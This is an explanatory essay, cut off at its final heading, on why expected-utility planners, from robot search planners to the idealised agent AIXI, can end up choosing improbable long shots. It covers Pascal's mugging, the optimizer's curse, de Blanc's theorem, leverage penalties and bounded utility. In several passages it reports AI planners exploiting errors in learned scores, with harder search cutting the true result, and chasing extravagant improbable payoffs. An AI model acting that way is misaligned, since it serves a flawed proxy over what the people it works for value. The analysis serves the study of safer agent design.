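# Planning agents that choose long shots found by their own search

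## How a search for the best plan can end at a long shot

A planning agent is a person, organisation or computer program that decides what to do by comparing possible plans before acting. The usual rule for comparing them comes from decision theory, the study of how such choices ought to be made. Under this rule, the agent judges how good each possible outcome of a plan would be, weights that value by the outcome's probability, and chooses the plan with the highest total. The rule works well for insurance, investment and most everyday decisions. In extreme cases, however, a plan that will almost certainly achieve nothing can have the highest total, either because its one good outcome would be extremely good or because the agent has badly misjudged the plan. Philosophers have mostly discussed cases in which a stranger proposes such a plan to the agent, but an agent that searches through a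 great many plans can also find one on its own.

### Planning as search

A *plan* is any action or sequence of actions that an agent could carry out. To choose a plan by search, the agent generates candidates and predicts the possible outcomes of each, with their probabilities. For each plan, it multiplies every outcome's probability by that outcome's value to the agent and adds up the products to get the plan's *expected utility*. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. A plan with a 30% chance of 200 units and a 70% chance of 10 has an expected utility of 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 10 = 67, so the agent would choose a plan certain to yield 70 instead.

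An agent has to compute a plan's expected utility from its own predictions, and the result, its *value estimate* for the plan, may be wrong. The agent has only these estimates to use in the last of the four steps.

Some robot planners work in nearly this way. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that propose sequences of movements, predict the result of each with a learned model of the world, and score the prediction by how close it comes to an image of the goal. One such planner draws 300 sequences, uses the ten best to decide where to draw the next 300, and repeats this for 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 candidates to settle on a single plan. It predicts one outcome per candidate and assigns no probabilities, but it still takes the best score. A person might weigh five options when making a decision, while a program routinely weighs thousands, and the number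 of candidates matters a great deal.

The candidates may include *long shots*, plans whose expected utility comes almost entirely from an outcome with a tiny probability and an enormous value. None of the four steps screens them out, so the agent ranks them on the same scale as ordinary plans and sometimes chooses one.

### Pascal's mugging, with and without the mugger

The best-known illustration is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a slight chance of an infinite heavenly reward justifies religious belief. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, replaced the infinite reward with a finite threat. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out. The story is almost certainly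 false, but the number is so large that multiplying it by any probability one would naturally assign to the story barely reduces it. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that acted on such calculations would base its decisions on tiny differences between tiny probabilities and disregard everything else at stake.

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the story into a dialogue with numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to pay him back tomorrow with interest. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal still declines, because he thinks such a large promise is much less likely to be kept than a small one. He can keep refusing as long as his probability falls faster than the promise grows. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he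 has them and will use them to deliver on any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Because that probability applies to promises of every size, the mugger can now simply raise the offer. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair exchange. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 100 days. Pascal values each extra day as much as the last, so he hands over the wallet.

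The mugger makes the story vivid but also easy to dismiss. He has an obvious motive to lie, and anyone who pays him will meet more muggers. In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky wondered whether the reluctance to pay might be an instinct against being exploited by arguments that anybody could make. A policy of never dealing with muggers seems to solve the problem.

Refusing the mugger helps only when there is a mugger to refuse. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) regretted not having made clear that the problem was "general to situations beyond the Mugger". He attributed it to the way conventional decision theory combines with conventional rules for assigning probabilities, and said the mugger was only an illustration. Earlier that year, a commenter called Kindly had made the same point under Pentashagon's (2013) post *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging*: "The scariest version of Pascal's mugging is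 the mugger-less one." Kindly observed that there are very many hypotheses about how the world works, and that under some of them a bizarre action has wonderful results. An agent can think of such hypotheses itself, without a mugger to suggest them.

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, gives a more sober case, with no mugger adjusting a promise to fit his victim's weaknesses. Donors who want to do as much good as they can have two options. They can buy nets that protect children from disease, an option whose effects they understand well, or they can fund a speculative project that would benefit far more people if it succeeded. When they honestly try to estimate how much good each would do, the speculative project may still get the higher estimate.

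An agent searching through many plans is in a position like the donors', but with a much longer list of projects. It has no motive to suspect and no policy of refusal to adopt. Yet the final step of its search resembles the mugger's method, although no one intends it to. The mugger raises the promise until the product of probability and value is large enough. The agent compares thousands of candidates and selects the one with the largest estimated product.

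### A right estimate and a wrong one

A long shot can win such a comparison for either of two reasons, and most of the disagreement about what to do depends on which one applies.

In the first case, the agent's value estimate is right. The probability is as small as the agent thinks, the payoff is as large, and their product exceeds that of any other plan on the list. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, compares a donation that would save a life from malaria with a donation to research that has a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of succeeding because of the gift. If the research would do enough good, the second donation has the higher expected value, although the donor will almost certainly have let a person die for nothing. Philosophers use *fanaticism* to mean the view that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than any modest certainty. Wilkinson defends this conclusion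 despite finding it hard to believe. Better information would not change the agent's choice, because the agent has made no mistake about the facts, so any objection has to be to the rule of choosing the highest expected value or to the values that went into it.

One reply is that such cases should be rare in practice. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, argues that anyone who plans a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certainly doomed, and that when an outcome matters enormously, there should be another way to affect it with a better chance of success. If so, a thorough search would also find the better plan, which would score higher on the same calculation. The reply is plausible, but it is a conjecture about which plans exist. Yudkowsky also limits it to impacts no larger than the known universe. *Pascal's Muggle* treats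 stakes on that scale as unproblematic and reserves the term "Pascal's mugging" for payoffs that grow far faster than any ordinary penalty for improbability can shrink them.

In the second case, the long shot wins because the agent's estimate is wrong. Very small probabilities are hard to judge, and Russell points out that the difference between two of them can change a decision. Had Pascal put the mugger's honesty at 10<sup>−19</sup> instead of 10<sup>−16</sup>, the promised days would have had an expected value of a tenth of a day, and he would have kept his wallet. Few people could say what evidence would justify one figure over the other. An agent that makes such errors about a single plan may as easily underrate it as overrate it, but an agent that picks the best of thousands tends to pick one it has overrated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's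 Curse* describes a related effect, in which an agent that optimises a proxy for what people value tends to end up where the proxy most overstates that value.

Existing planners show the second cause, though without the astronomical payoffs. According to Jia and colleagues, when prediction errors are large, the candidate with the best score is usually the one the model overestimates most. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested simulated robots that planned to maximize a score learned from human preferences, and found that searching harder cut the true result by up to 76%.

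Better estimates, or a suitable discount on existing ones, help with only the second of these two causes. Russell makes the same distinction, between a theoretical problem about what the standard theory recommends and a practical one about misjudged probabilities. In Russell's analysis, allowing for one's own errors changes how large a payoff must be for the long shot to win, but some payoffs are still large enough.

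### An example with 10,000 long shots

The following example illustrates the second cause with invented numbers.

An agent has one ordinary plan, which is certain to yield 90 units and which it values correctly. It also has 10,000 long shots, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of yielding a billion units and otherwise yielding nothing. The true expected utility of each long shot is 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 1, so the agent should choose the ordinary plan by its own rule.

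The agent knows the payoffs but has to estimate the probabilities. Each estimate is the true probability multiplied by 10<sup>*Z*</sup>, where *Z* is drawn independently for each estimate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two-thirds of the estimates therefore fall within a factor of ten of the truth. That is not especially careless for events this rare. Russell models errors in the same way, and in one illustration gives Pascal a standard deviation of three.

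Since the true expected utility is 1, the agent's value estimate for a long shot is 10<sup>*Z*</sup>. It exceeds 90 when *Z* is greater than log<sub>10</sub> 90, or about 1.95, which happens 2.5% of the time. An agent considering only one long shot would therefore choose correctly in 39 cases out of 40. But the chance that none of *n* long shots looks better than the ordinary plan is about 0.975<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to one half when *n* is about 27.

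With 10,000 long shots, some 250 look better than the ordinary plan, and the agent takes the best-looking one. The error in its estimate depends on how large the largest of 10,000 normal draws tends to be. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average of that maximum, (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>. For *n* = 10,000 it comes to about 3.86 standard deviations, which puts the agent's estimate at 10<sup>3.86</sup>, or roughly 7,000. The ordinary plan is valued at 90, so the agent chooses the long shot, which is worth 1.

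| Long shots considered | Chance that at least one looks better than the ordinary plan | Typical overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | none |
| 10 | 23% | 35-fold |
| 27 | 50% | 100-fold |
| 100 | 92% | 320-fold |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 1,700-fold |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 7,000-fold |

The agent can choose a long shot even when its estimate of the chance of success seems suitably low, in this case about seven in a million.

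Some of the distortion exists before any selection. Errors that are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale are lopsided on an ordinary one, because a step up adds more than a step down takes away. Russell shows this with the probabilities 10<sup>−16</sup>, 10<sup>−15</sup> and 10<sup>−14</sup>, whose average is nearly four times the middle value. In the example, this raises the average value estimate of a long shot to about 14, although half of the estimates lie below the true figure of 1. An average of 14 would still leave the long shots far behind the ordinary plan, and the rest of the distortion comes from choosing the plan with the highest estimate.

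The result depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, it would take about 15,000 long shots to give even odds of a wrong choice, and the agent with 10,000 would choose wrongly a little over a third of the time. The result also depends on whether the errors are independent. If the agent made the same error about every long shot, say by being too credulous about miracles in general, the length of the list would make no difference and the chance of a wrong choice would stay at 2.5%. Real errors are presumably partly shared and partly particular to each plan.

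If each long shot paid 100 billion units instead of one billion, the example would become a case of the first cause. The true expected utility of each long shot would be 100, so an agent with perfect estimates would also pass over the certain 90. An observer could hardly tell this agent from the mistaken one, since both give up 90 units and almost certainly get nothing. The mistaken agent would also learn little from failing, because it expected to succeed only seven times in a million. It would have to fail several hundred thousand times before the record weighed heavily against its estimate.

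## A planner that counts every computable possibility

The agent in the last example compared 10,001 plans and considered at most two outcomes for each. An idealised planner would consider every outcome. The standard model of such a planner is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, works out how each policy would fare in each one, and adopts the policy with the best weighted average result. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but the definition lets us prove things about an agent that applies the expected-utility rule without short cuts.

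The weights come from a *prior*, the probabilities an agent assigns before it has any evidence. AIXI uses a kind of prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Each hypothesis conventionally has the weight 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, where *K* is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*). Every extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than another starts out about a million times less probable.

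The usual form of AIXI adds up rewards from a fixed range and discounts later ones, so the total has an upper limit. Problems arise when someone gives such an agent a goal with no upper limit, such as the number of people who live happily.

### Why improbability does not keep up

Solomonoff's measure halves a program's weight with every bit of length but ignores the time and memory the program would need, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging*. A short program can therefore describe a world of any size. Yudkowsky's example uses a notation in which 3^3 is 27 and 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. The next step up, 3^^^3, is a tower of threes with that many levels. It has far more digits than the known universe has atoms, so nobody could write it out, but a program of a few lines would compute it if given enough time.

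Suppose a hypothesis in which some action benefits 3^^^3 people takes 1,000 bits to write down. Its weight is 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>, and dividing 3^^^3 by 10<sup>301</sup> makes almost no difference. The weight could cancel the payoff only if the hypothesis were vastly longer. The table gives the length required.

| Payoff in units | Bits at which the weight cancels the payoff |
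|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> (the days that Bostrom's mugger promises) | 60 |
| 10<sup>80</sup> (atoms in the visible universe) | 266 |
| 10<sup>100</sup> (a googol) | 332 |
| 10 to the power of a googol (a googolplex) | 3.3 × 10<sup>100</sup> |
| 3^^^3 | about 1.6 times a tower of threes one level shorter |

The jump between the third row and the fourth is why *Pascal's Muggle* says that outrunning the penalty takes "at least two exponentiations". The penalty is a single exponential, and a googolplex results from exponentiating twice. Yudkowsky argues that if the mugger promises to save a googol lives, one can answer that the story is more complicated than it sounds, because a full account of the mugger's home universe, its laws and his state of mind would surely take more than 332 bits. If the mugger promises to save a googolplex lives, the same answer would require the story to be a googol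 bits long, which is absurd.

By the same arithmetic, payoffs on the scale of the visible universe do not cause this trouble. If no payoff exceeds about 10<sup>80</sup>, hypotheses beyond a certain length contribute less and less, and the total converges. The agent can still choose an ordinary long shot, but it has definite totals to compare.

### De Blanc's theorem

In 2006, Yudkowsky discussed a variant of the problem with Peter de Blanc, who later proved two theorems about it. The simpler theorem, in his *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), concerns an agent that feeds a number into an unknown function and cares about the number that comes out. If a computer can calculate the agent's utility function, the expected utility of an untried input converges if and only if the utility function is bounded, meaning its values stay between two fixed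 limits.

Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the argument to an agent that alternates between acting and receiving a perception forever. An environment is a rule that turns the agent's actions so far into its next perception. De Blanc assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability. He also assumes that a computer can calculate a positive lower bound on each environment's probability from the place of the corresponding program in a numbered list of all programs. Solomonoff's prior meets both conditions.

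The remaining assumptions are that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions and that it has no upper limit. Specifically, for any target, some finite sequence of perceptions guarantees at least that much utility whatever comes afterwards, and a program can confirm the guarantee. A program, which de Blanc calls *H*, can therefore take any target and search until it finds perceptions that meet it.

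The proof next requires a supply of enormous numbers. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs on the list outputs when given the input 0, ignoring programs that never stop. For any computable function *f*, *B*(*n*) is larger than *f*(*n*) for infinitely many values of *n*. Suppose instead that this happened for only finitely many values. Then, for some large enough constant *c*, *f*(*n*) + *c* would be larger than *B*(*n*) for every *n*. But a standard result in computability theory guarantees a program that uses its own number on the list, *m*, and outputs *f*(*m*) + *c*. This program is among the first *m*, so *B*(*m*) is at least *f*(*m*) + *c*, which is a contradiction.

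For each *n*, one of the first *n* programs outputs the record value, *B*(*n*). De Blanc constructs an environment that reproduces everything the agent has perceived so far, runs this program to obtain *B*(*n*), uses *H* to find perceptions worth at least that much, and gives them to the agent.

For infinitely many of these environments, the payoff is large enough to offset the low probability. A computer can mechanically turn a program into an environment of this kind, so it can also calculate a lower limit on the environment's probability. Let 1/*r*(*n*) be the lowest such limit among the first *n*. The function *r* is computable and *B* grows faster than every computable function, so *B*(*n*) is at least as large as *r*(*n*) for infinitely many *n*. In each of those cases, the utility is at least *B*(*n*) and the probability is at least 1/*r*(*n*), so their product is at least 1. These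 environments fit everything the agent has seen, so Bayes' rule can only make them more probable.

The sum that defines expected utility therefore contains infinitely many terms of at least 1, so it is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, the same construction produces infinitely many large negative terms, and the sum is always undefined. This holds for every policy the agent could adopt.

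De Blanc's environments give rewards regardless of what the agent does, so the theorem doesn't prove that the agent will chase a long shot. The agent fails earlier, when it evaluates its plans, because it has no usable value for any of them and so no reason to prefer one to another.

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions, because it means that a stream of perceptions alone can produce a vast payoff. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper. It is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends and not about the family and friends themselves. Without it the theorem does not apply, and whether the sum converges depends on the particular utility function. De Blanc thinks the argument may extend to some other functions. That seems likely for goals such as the number of happy people,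 because a program that describes a world with 3^^^3 of them can be short, but establishing it would take a further proof.

De Blanc lists four possible solutions, one of which is to give up this assumption. Another is to use a utility function that no computer can calculate. For example, if an agent valued a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity, utility would be unbounded but its expected value could still be finite. A third is to exclude some computable environments from consideration, but this requires deciding which ones. The fourth, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest, is to bound the utility function, because the sums are then certain to converge.

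### Totals that swing

A working planner would consider the more likely outcomes, then some less likely ones, and stop when it ran out of time, rather than add up infinitely many terms. This is good enough for most everyday decisions, because each further outcome changes the total by less than the one before.

When a planner has unlimited utility and a Solomonoff-type prior, the less likely outcomes matter more. Suppose a chart shows everything a plan might lead to, from the most likely outcomes on the left to the least likely on the right, with each outcome's height showing its probability times its value. The points on the left lie close to zero, and those further right spread out above and below it, like a funnel on its side that widens to the right.

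Suppose the familiar outcomes of the ordinary plan add up to 90. The agent then thinks of a strange possibility that adds 5,000, a stranger one that subtracts 10 million, and one stranger still that adds 10<sup>30</sup>. Its total goes from 90 to 5,090, then to about minus 10 million, and then to about 10<sup>30</sup>. Thinking for longer does not bring the agent closer to the right answer, because there is no right answer. If it ignores possibilities below some fixed probability, the total depends mainly on whatever lies just above the cut-off. The agent starts to behave as if it were chasing long shots, because it ranks highest the plan that does most to promote the most extravagant possibility it has considered so far.

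One could try to compare infinite totals instead of avoiding them. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) does this for gambles such as the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every toss of a coin until the game ends. Each possible prize is twice as large as the previous one and half as likely, so each adds the same amount to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. The paper assigns the game an infinite number that obeys ordinary arithmetic, which makes a 10% chance of playing worth a tenth as much as playing for certain. Such gambles can then be ranked, but the ranking violates the continuity axiom of standard decision theory, under which any prize loses its appeal once the chance of winning it is small enough. (One can keep the axiom by allowing infinitely small probabilities.) An agent with such a ranking could choose between plans again, but it would give up any guaranteed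 finite payoff for any ordinary chance of playing the game, however small.

### Whether opposite long shots cancel

A natural reply is that such far-fetched possibilities should not affect a decision. Donating to charity might please an invisible being who hands out a googolplex happy lives, but keeping the money might please it just as much. If every fantastic outcome of one plan has an equally probable counterpart under the others, the agent can ignore them all and compare the plans by their ordinary outcomes.

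Hiller and Hasan (2023) defend this reply in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, a dialogue that continues Bostrom's. A stranger asks the mugger how likely it is that one of his friends will reward Pascal just as lavishly for refusing. The mugger calls this idle speculation, and Pascal answers that it seems no less likely to him than the original promise. On this view, the mugger's trick is to mention a remote possibility on one side of the choice but not the matching possibilities on the other. Once Pascal notices them, he can disregard the possibilities on both sides, however large the payoffs.

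Hiller and Hasan do not recommend ignoring a probability just because it is small. Driving adds only slightly to the risk of climate damage, but staying at home carries no matching risk, so the driver has to count it. The mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out at any one of countless instants in the next few seconds. The chance at any particular instant is negligible, but Pascal should still step back, because doing so lowers the chance at every instant. Hiller and Hasan add that a being with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's demand for it is evidence that he lacks such powers.

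Infinite payoffs cancel easily. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025), a blog post, points out that for any action one can imagine a god who rewards it infinitely. All actions then have the same infinite expected utility, including obviously stupid ones, and the post treats this absurdity as an argument against infinite utilities. Finite payoffs have definite sizes, so they cancel only if they balance exactly. In *Pascal's Muggle* Yudkowsky argues that they will not. Even if saving and killing 3^^^3 people were equally probable beforehand, the mugger's claim that he would save them is bound to favour one hypothesis slightly over the other.

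A tiny difference in the chance of an enormous payoff can outweigh an ordinary payoff. Suppose two plans each have a chance of about 10<sup>−301</sup> of producing a googolplex units, and the two chances differ by one part in a trillion. In expectation, the difference is worth a googolplex divided by 10<sup>313</sup> units, a number that still has very nearly a googol digits. The 90 units that the ordinary plan guarantees would not affect the comparison.

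Hiller and Hasan reply that some possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but that Pascal has no reason to assign either side the greater total. They accept that he should perhaps take the offer if the totals really differed. This defence is reasonable for a person, whose opinions about magical strangers are vague, but it does not carry over to AIXI, which assigns every hypothesis an exact weight and has no rule that makes the weights equal.

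A planner with limited time has a different problem, because its search can mislead it much as the mugger misleads Pascal. The planner takes a candidate plan, looks for possible results, and keeps the plan if one is enormous. It may never check whether the ordinary plan could lead to the same result. One possible remedy, based on Hiller and Hasan's argument, is to search just as hard for the same payoff under the other plans whenever the planner finds a long shot. This would rule out many fantasies, but not plans that really do make the payoff more likely, which an effective search is good at finding.

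### A penalty for large impact

If the payoffs do not cancel, the agent might instead assign lower probabilities to larger payoffs. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries this before he meets the mugger. He puts the chance that the mugger will deliver *x* days of bliss at 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> × (*x* + 1,000), which keeps the expected value of any promise below a millionth of a day of bliss. The mugger then announces that 2<sup>*x*</sup> colleagues are silently making the same promise, and the expected total becomes infinite again. Pascal could switch to a function that falls faster, but the mugger asks what reason he has to do so other than wanting to keep his wallet.

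The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a reason, which Yudkowsky sets out in *Pascal's Muggle* and calls a leverage penalty. If *X* people exist, only a few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of the rest. Someone who does not know which of the *X* people they are should therefore put their chance of being in that position at no more than a small multiple of 1/*X*. The penalty grows in proportion to the number of people at stake, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

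Yudkowsky's main objection is that the penalty can make an agent impossible to persuade. Suppose the mugger promises to save a googolplex lives, and Pascal refuses because the prior probability is about one in a googolplex. The mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. Pascal still has to refuse, since he would need more than a googol bits of evidence and no human brain can take in that much. Later, a colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. If they are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and anyone alive today might affect whether that happens. So Pascal has to reject the equations as well.

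The objection loses its force on smaller scales. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, and that its future depends on the 100 billion or so humans who have lived so far. The penalty for being one of those humans is around 10<sup>−68</sup>, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Yudkowsky estimates that human eyes take in a million bits a second, so looking around the room provides enough evidence.

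Even with 3^^^3 lives at stake, the penalty may not make the agent as unresponsive to evidence as the story suggests. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more probable if the mugger is honest. The probability that he will save 3^^^3 lives then rises from 1 in 3^^^3 to a billion in 3^^^3, the expected benefit rises in proportion to a billion lives, and the agent hands over the five dollars. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, because the agent pays while still almost certain that the payment will do no good. He would prefer an agent that responded to such surprising evidence by questioning its original probability, but he admits that he cannot state this rule precisely.

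The leverage penalty also has to be combined with the older complexity penalty. Under the leverage penalty alone, a probability of 1/*N* for saving *N* lives contributes one expected life, and adding this up over every possible *N* gives infinity. Yudkowsky expects the sums to converge once the complexity penalty is included. If they do, de Blanc's theorem cannot apply, so the combined prior has no computable lower limit of the kind the theorem assumes.

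Hanson's argument also doesn't cover every large utility. It is about power over other people, and Yudkowsky extends it to influence over other points in a network of causes. But an agent of de Blanc's kind could assign a utility of 3^^^3 to seeing a particular pattern of dots. An environment that showed it the pattern would give it no unusual influence over anything, so even the extended argument gives no reason to think that environment improbable. Yudkowsky offered the combined penalty as his best idea so far and described the problem as "wide-open".

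### What a bound on utility buys

Bounding the utility function avoids these difficulties by limiting the payoffs instead of the probabilities. If no outcome is worth more than *B*, an outcome with probability *p* adds at most *pB* to the total. This maximum shrinks as outcomes become less probable, and the expected utility of every plan is finite.

A best plan may not exist even when every plan has a finite value. Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's rewards with a more general utility function. In their example, an agent may press a button once, at any time *t*, for a utility of 1 − 1/*t*. Utility never exceeds 1, but waiting one more step is always better than pressing now, and never pressing yields nothing. They therefore require utility to be continuous, which here means that events far enough in the future barely affect it, and prove that an optimal policy then exists. In their setting,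 with finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a continuous utility function is always bounded, so the infinite sums in de Blanc's theorem do not arise for this generalised AIXI.

The bound also changes which gambles the agent accepts, even though it preserves the ranking of guaranteed outcomes. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* suggested replacing each utility *x* with *x*/(*x* + 1), which never reaches 1, and argued that nothing is lost because every outcome keeps its place in the order. The table uses a version with an adjustable bound, *Bx*/(*B* + *x*), to show how choices between gambles can change. This function is almost equal to *x* when *x* is small compared with *B*, and it approaches *B* as *x* grows. The table applies it to the choice between a guaranteed 90 units and a one-in-a-billion chance of 100 billion. An agent without a bound would value that chance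 at 100.

| Bound *B* | Certain 90 units | One-in-a-billion chance of 100 billion | Ceiling for any one-in-a-billion chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 10<sup>11</sup> | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 90 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 10<sup>80</sup> | 90 | 100 | 10<sup>71</sup> |

A low bound keeps the agent away from long shots and protects against some mistaken estimates. In the earlier example, a bound of ten million would have cut the agent's estimate for the best-looking long shot from about 7,000 to about 70, and the agent would have kept its 90.

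However, with the low bound of *B* = 1,000, the agent prefers a certain 999,000 units to a 99.9% chance of any larger amount. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories with this feature timid, because they allow an agent to pass up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. They prove that every theory must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. A reckless theory trades any certainty for a tiny chance of something vast, and a non-transitive one allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

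A bound on value is harder to justify if the agent is supposed to care about people equally. *Evaluating the Infinite* notes that, under a bound, an additional happy life can no longer have the same value regardless of how many others there are. Wilkinson lists as a drawback of avoiding fanaticism that rankings come to depend on remote events the choice cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. A bound on total value could have this effect because the more good the world already contains, the less another life adds. The agent would then need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding how much risk to take today. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that theories that value each life equally and bound only the agent's attitude to risk sometimes recommend a gamble that is better for no one and worse for some.

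Raising the bound reduces these drawbacks for the outcomes an agent is likely to meet, but it also lets the agent choose long shots again. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a series of trades that each multiply the length of a happy life by ten and lower the chance of getting it by 0.1%. Each trade looks attractive, but after some 50,000 of them the agent has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of living for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years and will almost certainly die soon. An agent that values years by the formula above with a bound of 10<sup>80</sup> would stop after about 83 trades, with a 92% chance of success, so the bound works well in this case. If each trade still multiplied the years by ten but halved the chance, the same agent, starting from one certain year, would accept 80 trades in a row and end up with less than one chance in 10<sup>24</sup> of getting anything.

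## A decision analyst who funds the best-looking project

AIXI gives every hypothesis an exact weight by definition. Decision analysts, who advise companies and charities on which projects to fund, have to estimate each project's value from limited data, so some of their estimates will be wrong. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the project with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. They also proposed a correction, which lets us ask how many long shots an agent would still choose if it allowed properly for its own errors.

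### Why the winner disappoints

An estimate is *unbiased* if, for a project of any given true value, repeated estimates would average out at that value. Suppose a client receives one unbiased estimate for each of several projects and funds the project with the highest. Its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for whichever project is truly best, since otherwise the client would have funded that one. The best project's estimate averages out at its true value, and no project is worth more than the best. Writing *V* for an estimate, *μ* for a true value and E for an average over many repetitions:

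E[*V*<sub>funded</sub>] ≥ E[*V*<sub>best</sub>] = *μ*<sub>best</sub> ≥ E[*μ*<sub>funded</sub>]

The expected disappointment is the average amount by which the chosen project's estimated value exceeds its true value. If three projects are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With thirty projects, it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

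Real projects differ in value, which reduces the disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first thought. After a reader questioned their numbers, they found a mistake in their simulation and issued a correction in 2007. The table gives some of the results for three projects whose true values are evenly spaced. Both the spacing and the disappointment are in standard deviations of the error.

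| Gap between neighbouring projects | Chance of funding the best one | Expected disappointment | Figure first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With a gap of 1, the client funds the best project nearly three times out of four but gets about half a standard deviation less than estimated. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) describes the curse as excessive optimism about the chosen option rather than a tendency to choose badly. If every estimate is equally reliable and the analysts have no other reason to favour one project, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

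The analyst also chooses worse projects when some estimates are much less reliable than others. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes. All 30 drew their true effects from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The evaluator's error had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" programmes and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. A speculative programme looked best 93% of the time, but it usually wasn't the best. An evaluator who considered only the grounded programmes and funded the best-looking one saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose from all 30.

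Long shots are among the most speculative options, so a search that mixes them with ordinary plans resembles titotal's mixed list, but with far more candidates and far larger errors.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's correction is a form of *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates the idea in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011) with a website that ranks beers. The website treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

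In Smith and Winkler's version, the size of the likely error does the job of the number of reviews. The analyst starts with a prior for the true values, here a normal distribution with a known mean and a standard deviation *σ*<sub>true</sub>. The errors are also normal, with a standard deviation *σ*<sub>error</sub>. Bayes' rule then gives:

corrected estimate = *α* × estimate + (1 − *α*) × prior mean

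*α* = 1 / (1 + (*σ*<sub>error</sub> / *σ*<sub>true</sub>)<sup>2</sup>)

For titotal's grounded programmes, *α* is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The prior mean is zero, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For the speculative programmes, *α* is 0.2, so one needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally with a grounded programme. After this correction, the simulated evaluator chose a grounded programme about 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two kinds 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

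Even unbiased estimates need correcting. An estimate is unbiased if, for a fixed true value, many such estimates would average out to that value. The client, however, has a fixed set of estimates and doesn't know the true values. Smith and Winkler call this a question of "proper conditioning". The corrected figure is the average of the possible true values, weighted by their probabilities given the estimate. Because this holds for every project on the list, choosing the highest corrected figure introduces no new bias.

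If an agent's value estimates were already averages of this kind, the curse would not affect them, and correcting them again would make them worse. The blog post *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* raises this as a practical danger. Analysts often lower a figure that looks too good to be true, and if a client then lowers it again for the same reason, the same doubt is counted twice.

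### The 10,000 long shots after correction

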